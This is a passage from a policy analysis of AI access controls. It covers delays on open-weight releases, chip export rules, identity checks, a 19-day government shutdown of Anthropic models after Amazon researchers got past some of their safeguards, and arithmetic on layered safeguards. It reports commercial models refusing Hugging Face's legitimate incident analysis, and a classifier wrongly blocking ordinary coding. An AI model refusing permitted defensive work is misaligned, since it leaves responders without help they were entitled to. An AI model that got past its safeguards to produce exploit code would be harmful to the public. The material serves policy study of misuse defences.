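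Lambert's prediction is testable, and events so far mostly fit it. The attacks on South Korean banks, which used GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model, did real damage without crippling the country's financial system. But a month or two is a short trial, and GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. By its maker's figures, reported by KIberblick, it also trailed Claude Fable 5 at exploiting flaws, though it slightly outscored it at finding them. The absence of a disaster is therefore better evidence about GLM-5.3 than about the stronger models that will follow it, and it is not evidence about biological risks.

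### Conditions and safeguards before release

Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so there is a good argument for requiring a higher standard of safety before a developer publishes them than before it offers the same model through an API. Z.ai came close to applying such a standard voluntarily. It introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety assessment, because the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

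A two-week delay would give the hospital's specialist time to deal with 20 more flaws. A longer delay would help more, but a developer that delays alone loses customers to competitors, and a law in one country does not bind developers in another.

An assessment is also of limited use if it tests safeguards that users can remove. Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two work only where a host runs them, so people who download the model get only the third. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers should therefore base the decision to publish a model on what it can do when it refuses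 nothing.

Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer than training a model to refuse, but the weekend test on Evo 2 suggests that a coding agent can help restore some of what was removed. No known safeguard reliably holds up against a skilled user who has the weights. Research on more durable safeguards is therefore worth funding, but it does not yet justify publishing a dangerous model.

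### Controlling remote access to chips

The US rule of November 2026 targets computing power instead of weights. BIS (2026), the American export control bureau, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. A data centre, or a group of linked ones, falls under the rule once it provides Chinese and other covered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

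A server with eight H100s is about 1% of the threshold, so the rule does not affect a criminal who rents one to run a downloaded model, and it was not designed to. It could still lengthen the adaptation buffer, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and may take longer to train new ones with fewer chips. It would not affect the weights they have already released.

The same rule formally removes an export control category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 for certain AI model weights. US export policy now focuses on chips.

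### Chokepoints and better defence

Toner proposes making society harder to attack instead of trying to control models indefinitely. In biology, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and producing vaccines faster. A downloaded model can give advice without any provider's knowledge, but its user still needs DNA. Screening therefore works equally well whether the advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, though not against someone who can make DNA on a benchtop synthesiser.

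Attacks on software have no comparable physical chokepoint, so defence depends on repairing flaws and delivering the repairs quickly, as the Firefox test illustrates. If updates reached users sooner, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that trying to stop models from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience, partly because rules for AI companies are easier to justify than rules for everyone else.

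Defence can also be too slow. Toner warns that several new threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

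## Who is shut out, and who decides

People who lose access to a closed model can often switch to an open-weight one, but it is usually weaker. Some have done nothing suspicious but hold the wrong passport, have no passport, or have no employer to vouch for them. In June 2026 a US government order about two of Anthropic's models cut off every customer, including Americans.

### Costs to honest users

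A refugee who has lost her papers may be unable to pass Anthropic's identity check, however legitimate her work. AI companies do not publish how many people this affects, so the scale is a guess. If 10 million people wanted a sensitive capability and 1% lacked an accepted document, the provider would turn away 100,000. If one person in a million wants to cause serious harm, the expected number in that group is 0.1. Even if malicious users were 100 times as common among people without documents, the expected number would be only ten.

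Some costs of restricting access are on record, while others are predictions:

| Who bears the cost | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| People without accepted documents | Providers accept only certain documents | Many honest people fail the check |
| Citizens of particular countries | Anthropic does not sell Claude in China; the June order also covered Canadians and other allies | Allied countries turn to Chinese or home-grown models |
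| Independent researchers | Individuals cannot apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Fewer people find and report flaws |
| Small organisations that need defence | They lost Fable 5 for 19 days | Criminals break into more of them |
| People whose identity data leaks | Leaks at other online services | A leak that links passports to AI use |

Identity checks could also harm people who pass them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. A similar leak from an AI company's supplier could be worse for a dissident or a security researcher if it connected their name to their work. Companies can limit the damage by deleting documents sooner. If people verify at a steady rate, a supplier that keeps each document for 30 days instead of three years holds about 97% fewer documents at any time.

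AI companies may soon hold more of this data. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the government's order.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Anthropic released the two models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding, with the help of classified tests, which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

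Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company not chosen as a partner could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

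The order does direct officials to help some defenders by making security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. But it relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it is unclear how agencies would pay for this.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

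Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were earlier versions of the pair it sells now, with Fable for the public and Mythos for selected partners. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call with White House officials on 11 June and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. According to the Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m.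 on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. This included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

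The shutdown hurt people with no connection to the alleged danger. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "existential". The order was meant to improve security, but it also interrupted one of the main independent security checks. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

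On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also wrongly blocked ordinary coding and debugging more often, so honest users still faced some disruption after the models came back.

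### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's supporters said that the threat was serious and that Anthropic was uncooperative. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities.

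Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave users almost no extra capability.

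Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models and the result, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what the report contained. The government has offered much less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to a different part of the department. The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the bypass was, but does not settle whether the company took officials' first calls seriously enough.

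The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering someone's questions over the internet may not count as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

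### Would identity checks have kept the models running?

If Anthropic had already known each user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. That is a good argument for verification, but a passport check would not have been enough, because the order exempted foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. A French engineer with a US residence permit would have needed to prove both nationality and residence status. Many people also use a model through an employer's software and have no account with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies may have to control this indirect access too. Even perfect checks would not have helped Legion's Canadian developers, the British evaluators or Anthropic's foreign staff.

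Verification could also make it easier to exclude people by nationality. A shutdown that hits American voters and companies gives the US government a reason to end it quickly. With reliable nationality data, the government could bar only foreigners, at a lower political cost, and might do so more often or for longer. Suppose that 70 million of a model's 100 million users are foreign. A 19-day shutdown for everyone costs 1.9 billion user-days. A ban on foreigners alone costs more if it lasts longer than:

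1.9 billion ÷ 70 million ≈ 27 days

This is still a prediction, but it has a small precedent. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. News reports identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The public learned of the cutoff only weeks later, from the press.

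Both readings can be right, because the nationality data that would have spared Americans from the June ban could also make the next ban easier to impose on everyone else. Anthropic could reduce this danger by asking for nationality only where a law already requires it, and by storing a yes or no answer instead of the passport.

### Access lists and unpublished rules

At first, companies alone decided who got early access to the strongest models. They now publish most of the requirements for their ordinary programmes, including the tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and rejected applicants can reapply. The US government's role is much less transparent. It approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos in spring, and trust deteriorated when Anthropic added about 50 more, according to Herrera and Nolan.

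In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which organisations could use new models. An official denied this, saying the companies decided the timing and scope of their releases. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The government finished its voluntary framework by 1 August but showed it only to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that few smaller or open-source developers were among them. A small developer cannot prepare for a review if only its larger competitors have read the rules. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked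 Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Kessler's testimony also raises doubts about how voluntary the framework is. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's process. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay by Louise Marie Hurel for the British think tank RUSI, adds that being a trusted partner is commercially valuable, and that without a common standard each company has to bargain with the government alone. Whoever controls the list can therefore reward obedient companies and punish others.

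In Anthropic's case, there was strong suspicion that the June order was a punishment. In February and March the government had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order, according to Fortune (2026). No published evidence proves a connection, but officials who act on secret criteria cannot easily prove that they acted fairly.

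The best defence of this secrecy and speed is that a dangerous bypass may leave no time for a public process. An AI agent can break into a network in hours, whereas a new regulation takes months. Publishing the exact tests might also help developers train their models to pass them. These are good reasons to let officials act first and to keep some technical details classified. They are much weaker reasons to avoid a review afterwards, as a simple comparison shows. A pause is worth its cost only while:

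chance that the danger is real × harm prevented per day > cost of the pause per day

Suppose the pause costs $20 million a day and the danger, if real, would cause $500 million of harm a day. At a 10% chance that the danger is real, the pause prevents $50 million of expected harm a day and is worth it. If tests then find that older models can do the same thing, the chance might fall to 1% and the benefit to $5 million a day, which is less than the pause costs. Ending the pause would then be the right decision, but that would happen within days only if someone were required to review the new evidence.

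### Comparing the remedies

Most critics accept that governments should sometimes block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the June order, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Five remedies would have affected the Fable case differently:

| Remedy | Likely effect in June 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic would have known what it had to fix | The two sides can still disagree about the facts |
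| Appeals | Anthropic and its customers could have contested the order | Courts are slow |
| Independent vetting bodies | Outsiders could have tested the bypass | They need access, money and independence |
| Subsidised access for defenders | Little, because nobody could use the models | Does not help people whom a rule excludes |
| Time limits | Officials would have had to justify each extension | Officials may renew automatically |

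Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that scores a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's tests, the June bypass would score very low on added ability. The scale would be more credible if smaller developers and outside researchers helped write it, since large companies could otherwise set a standard that suits them. Governments could publish the general criteria and keep the test questions secret.

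Ordinary courts can correct a bad decision, but slowly. On 27 August, six months after the government first imposed the "supply chain risk" designation, a federal judge struck it down, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". The controls on Fable lasted 19 days, so a case that took six months would have ended long after they did. An appeals panel would need to decide within days, and to hear customers such as Legion as well as the company that received the order.

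Independent bodies could supply the evidence for such a panel. Hurel contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials a published legal basis for evaluating models and lets them appoint independent experts to help. But evaluators everywhere lack an agreed definition of adequate access to models, and AI companies are reluctant to give regulators that access. Any future restriction should at least exempt trusted evaluators, because they are best placed to judge whether it is needed.

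Subsidies help a rural hospital that qualifies for a strong model but cannot pay for it. They do not address the separate injustice of rules that exclude a skilled researcher.

Time limits are probably the easiest of the five to adopt, since they need no new institution. If the June order had expired every seven days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, they would have had to justify it on 19 June and 26 June. Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, so the first deadline would have come when both sides most needed one. Hurel suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure rules now and leaving formal standards until later, to avoid waiting years for a complete system. Congress could make both the deadlines and the disclosure rules binding. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Washington to put a proper process into law.

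## The three controls compared on the same cases

Appeals and time limits can make a restriction fairer, but whether it is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents. How much harm know-your-customer (KYC) rules, capability gating and monitoring prevent depends on who the attacker is and whether they can get a similar model elsewhere.

### What carries over from biology

The three biological cases are useful guides to AI only where the conditions are similar. The table compares them.

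| | Is there a physical step? | Are suppliers few? | Can an operator see the work? | Is it slow enough to interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIY biology | Yes | No, except for synthetic DNA | Other members can in a shared laboratory, but nobody can at home | Yes, experiments take weeks |
| Gene synthesis | Yes | Fairly few, but benchtop machines need no supplier | The supplier sees the sequence but not what the customer does with it | Yes, the supplier can hold an order |
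| Cloud laboratories | Yes | Few so far | The operator has a record of every step but may not know the purpose | Yes, the operator can stop a run |
| Hosted AI agents | Not for software attacks, but biological ones still need laboratory work | Few for the strongest models | The provider sees requests and tool results | Often not for software attacks, usually for biological ones |
| Open-weight agents | As for hosted agents | Few developers, but anyone can copy the weights | Nobody can on the user's own machine | The pace is similar, but no provider can step in |

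Hosted agents are most like cloud laboratories, so lessons that depend on an operator apply well to them. The operator can refuse a job or stop it halfway, but customers it turns away can go to a careless competitor, and a customer can hide a project by dividing it among several operators.

The main lesson of gene synthesis, to check both the order and the customer, also applies to language models. For example, a question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone designing a weapon. Wybitul (2025) proposes a system for this in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Software would categorise the answer, and the provider would release it only to users with the right credential, such as a biosafety certificate.

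Lists of dangerous items, like the sequences of concern that DNA suppliers check for, are harder to transfer. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons, so experts can sometimes break a danger into parts. This approach seems more promising for biology than for software, where most of the parts are everyday skills.

Lessons that depend on a physical step or a slow pace don't apply to software attacks, but they still apply to biological ones, even when the attacker uses an open-weight model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Biosecurity therefore already relies heavily on checks that come after the model, such as those on DNA orders.

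### Four attackers

In the expected-harm formula, KYC mainly reduces the number of people with access, and it may also deter some people from trying. Gating reduces the chance of success. Monitoring also reduces that chance if the provider steps in early enough, and otherwise limits the damage by ending a campaign sooner. None of the three changes how many people want to cause harm.

| Attacker | KYC | Gating | Monitoring |
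|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled opportunist | Deters some and makes bans harder to escape | Large effect, unless they switch to an open-weight model | Likely to catch careless behaviour, but perhaps after the first victims |
| Skilled criminal group | A business expense | Slows the group but leaves its own skills | Can link repeated attacks, unless the group divides its work |
| Trusted insider | Almost no effect | Little effect if the job justifies access | The best chance of the three, but still a poor one |
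| State | Little effect, because a state can use a genuine institution | Little effect if it has a similar model | May expose a campaign but rarely ends it |

The opportunist depends most on the model's help, so blocking that help should have the largest effect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this effect for a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In this model, safeguards work by slowing the novice down. Refusals and classifiers make each useful answer slower to get, and each ban adds the time needed to get a new account past the KYC check. If, for example, an attack would take 20 days with an unrestricted model and safeguards add 40, anyone unwilling to spend 60 days gives up.

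However, the opportunist may not need that provider. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one, and assumes that opportunists usually have few other ways. The attacks on South Korean banks are evidence against that assumption, at least for software, because an apparently unskilled attacker mainly used open-weight models.

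A skilled criminal group can do some of the blocked work itself and can spread the cost of false identities over many victims. Chan and colleagues note that an organised group can also do more with the same information than a lone attacker, by pooling its members' skills and equipment. Filters on single requests are a weak defence against such a group. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that such filters work much better on one harmful question than on a long series of actions with several tools. A provider that looks for patterns over weeks has a better chance of catching the group, since a group that attacks for profit has to keep attacking.

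An insider such as the virologist in the earlier example may get past all three controls if she stays close to her usual work. Her employer is probably better placed than any AI company to notice a problem.

States are the hardest to keep out, though they may also gain the least. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help them less relative to their existing abilities, but warn that even a modest improvement could matter a great deal to a programme with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Commey points out that if a state already has an equally good model, a restriction leaves its abilities unchanged and only takes tools away from defenders. But some states still find hosted models worth using. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, chose Claude even though free open-weight models existed. Banning such a group probably hinders it somewhat,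 even if it can carry on with another model.

### When some attackers use an uncontrolled model

In the illustrative example, 200 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success produce 20 successes. Suppose that a control stops 80% of the attempts that use hosted models. If every attacker uses one, 4 successes remain. If half of them use an equally good model that nobody controls, the result is much worse:

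hosted: 100 attempts × 10% × (1 − 80%) = 2

uncontrolled: 100 attempts × 10% = 10

total = 12

Even a perfect control on hosted models would leave the 10 successes on the uncontrolled route. If the uncontrolled model is weaker and halves the chance of success, those attackers succeed 5 times and the total falls to 7. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore reduces successful attacks, but only on tasks where the weaker model is less likely to succeed.

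A control can also push attackers towards the uncontrolled route. Suppose that all 200 attempts begin on hosted models, and everyone whom the control stops tries again with the weaker model:

(40 × 10%) + (160 × 5%) = 4 + 8 = 12

The control has still prevented 8 of the 20 successes, but a provider that looked only at its own service would count 16.

Measures that work whichever model an attacker uses can prevent more successful attacks than a better control on hosted models alone. Suppose the attacks are biological, half the attackers use an equally good uncontrolled model, and the hosted control again leaves 12 successes. Raising that control's effectiveness from 80% to 100% would reduce the total to 10. Adding DNA screening that stopped half of the remaining attempts on both routes would reduce it to 6. Faster repair of software flaws could have the same effect on cyberattacks. Clymer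 and colleagues leave such measures out of their main argument, but note that their model could include them as a lower chance of success or less damage per success.

### Why the controls overlap

Developers commonly use several safeguards at once, so that one can stop what another misses. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this defence in depth. If KYC, gating and monitoring each stopped half of all attempts, and did so independently, the number of successes would be:

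20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

If half the attackers used an equally good uncontrolled model, the controls would reduce successes on the hosted route from 10 to 1.25. The 10 successes on the uncontrolled route would remain, for a total of about 11.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that the benefit of combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. They discuss techniques for making AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to controls on users. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one if they always failed in the same cases.

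| Controls on hosted models | Every attacker uses a hosted model | Half use an equally good uncontrolled model | Half use an uncontrolled model with half the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| One that stops 80% | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Three that each stop 50%, independently | 2.5 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Three that each stop the same 50% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Real controls fall somewhere between the last two rows, because attackers who get past one are often best able to get past the others. For example, a thief who steals a penetration tester's account may get past all three.

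Suppose that half of the 20 successes would come from careless attackers, whom each control stops 90% of the time, and half from careful ones, whom each stops only 10% of the time. Each control still stops 50% of attempts on average, but together they leave:

(10 × 0.1³) + (10 × 0.9³) = 0.01 + 7.29 = 7.3

That is almost three times the 2.5 expected under independence, and nearly all the remaining successes come from careful attackers. If those attackers also do more damage per success, expected harm falls proportionally less than the number of successes.

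The controls can also strengthen one another. Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks alone cannot detect gradual misuse, and that monitoring alone cannot trace it to a person. Multiplying the results of separate tests could therefore overstate or understate the controls' combined effect. A better test would have one group of testers, some with genuine credentials, try to get past all three controls together, and count how many succeed.

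### Cost, privacy, speed and reversibility

| | KYC | Gating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Cheap identity checks, but expensive checks of purpose | Wrongful refusals and reviews of applications | Reviewers' time and wrongful bans |
| Privacy | Someone stores identity documents | Applicants describe their work and employer | The provider examines users' activity |
| Speed | Acts before first use | Acts as soon as the user makes a request | Takes seconds for an automatic pause, and hours or longer for human review |
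| What the provider can undo | The requirement, but not a leak of documents | A block or an approval, but not the release of weights | A ban, but not the help already given |

Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user, and that even requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would add friction to only about 0.85% of requests. One classifier system wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests. The two percentages measure different burdens, since a biologist has to verify only once but could be wrongly refused at any time.

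Averages can also hide who is harmed most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes what happened when people in India had to pass an identity check, often by fingerprint, to collect subsidised food. Surveys in two states found that the check failed in roughly a tenth to a third of transactions, most often for manual workers with worn fingerprints, elderly people and disabled people. AI companies mostly use documents and selfies, so their failure rates may be very different, but a check that works for most customers can still repeatedly fail the same minority.

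Gating takes effect immediately, but it can also block defenders in an emergency, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Commey suggests that providers offer an emergency mode for verified responders, or that important organisations keep their own approved model in reserve.

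Monitoring works best against slow threats. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a way past all of a model's safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to become unacceptable, because a novice would still need a long time to carry out the attack. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time. A one-month response would be far too slow against an agent that can break into a network in five hours, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

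*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues for restricting capabilities when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. This is a sensible test of whether a restriction is justified despite these drawbacks. Help with dangerous pathogens meets the test fairly well. General help with programming does not, because restricting it would affect millions of honest users and defenders need the same skills.

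### Where published proposals disagree

Several proposals combine the controls in similar ways. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and Wybitul would both let everyone use the same model and check a user's permission only when a request involves a dual-use ability. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours verified access for defenders together with monitoring, as a middle course between limiting access to selected partners and opening it to everyone.

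The three papers disagree about how well software can judge content. Wybitul relies on classifiers to recognise sensitive answers. Feldman and colleagues trust software less to judge biological designs and rely more on the institution that vouches for the scientist. Chan and colleagues add that a model trained on DNA or proteins, unlike a chatbot, offers no conversation from which to judge the user's purpose. Both positions can be right, because Wybitul is mainly concerned with written answers and the other two with specialised biological models.

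The sources disagree more deeply about whether the uncontrolled route already makes access controls pointless. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that these controls stop working once capable models are widely available. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* agrees that they do not keep capable models from attackers, and adds that they exclude smaller defenders. It cites tests by the security company Aisle in which all eight models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which made the task much easier than finding the flaw in a whole operating system. The tests are good evidence that cheap models can recognise a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that they can replace the strongest models in an attack.

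Commey's model helps explain what the argument depends on, though it does not settle it. The model compares permanent control, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% and permanent control in 18%. These figures are not probabilities. Permanent control's share also ranged from 8% to 32%, depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions. Permanent control did best when opportunists would do a lot of harm and capable attackers would be slow to find a substitute.

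*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar case-by-case approach and recommends that developers publish weights only after a rigorous risk assessment. A stricter rule for open weights than for hosted models fits the evidence on reversibility, but leaves more power with the companies that host models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) counts protection from abuse by such companies as a benefit of open weights.

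Supporters of early access for defenders also disagree with its critics about who should choose the defenders. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes access rules that get stricter as a capability becomes more dangerous but always leave some defenders with access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI are too limited and that the US government should lead a larger effort. The R Street Institute wants the market to decide because it expects officials and large companies to favour established firms. The government's secret criteria in 2026 support that worry, but an open market would also sell to attackers.

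Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders act on it before attackers get a comparable model. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months to get such a model. Defenders with a one-year head start have an 11% chance of finishing first, and a longer head start would barely improve it. If defenders needed only a month on average, their chance would be 75% by the same formula.
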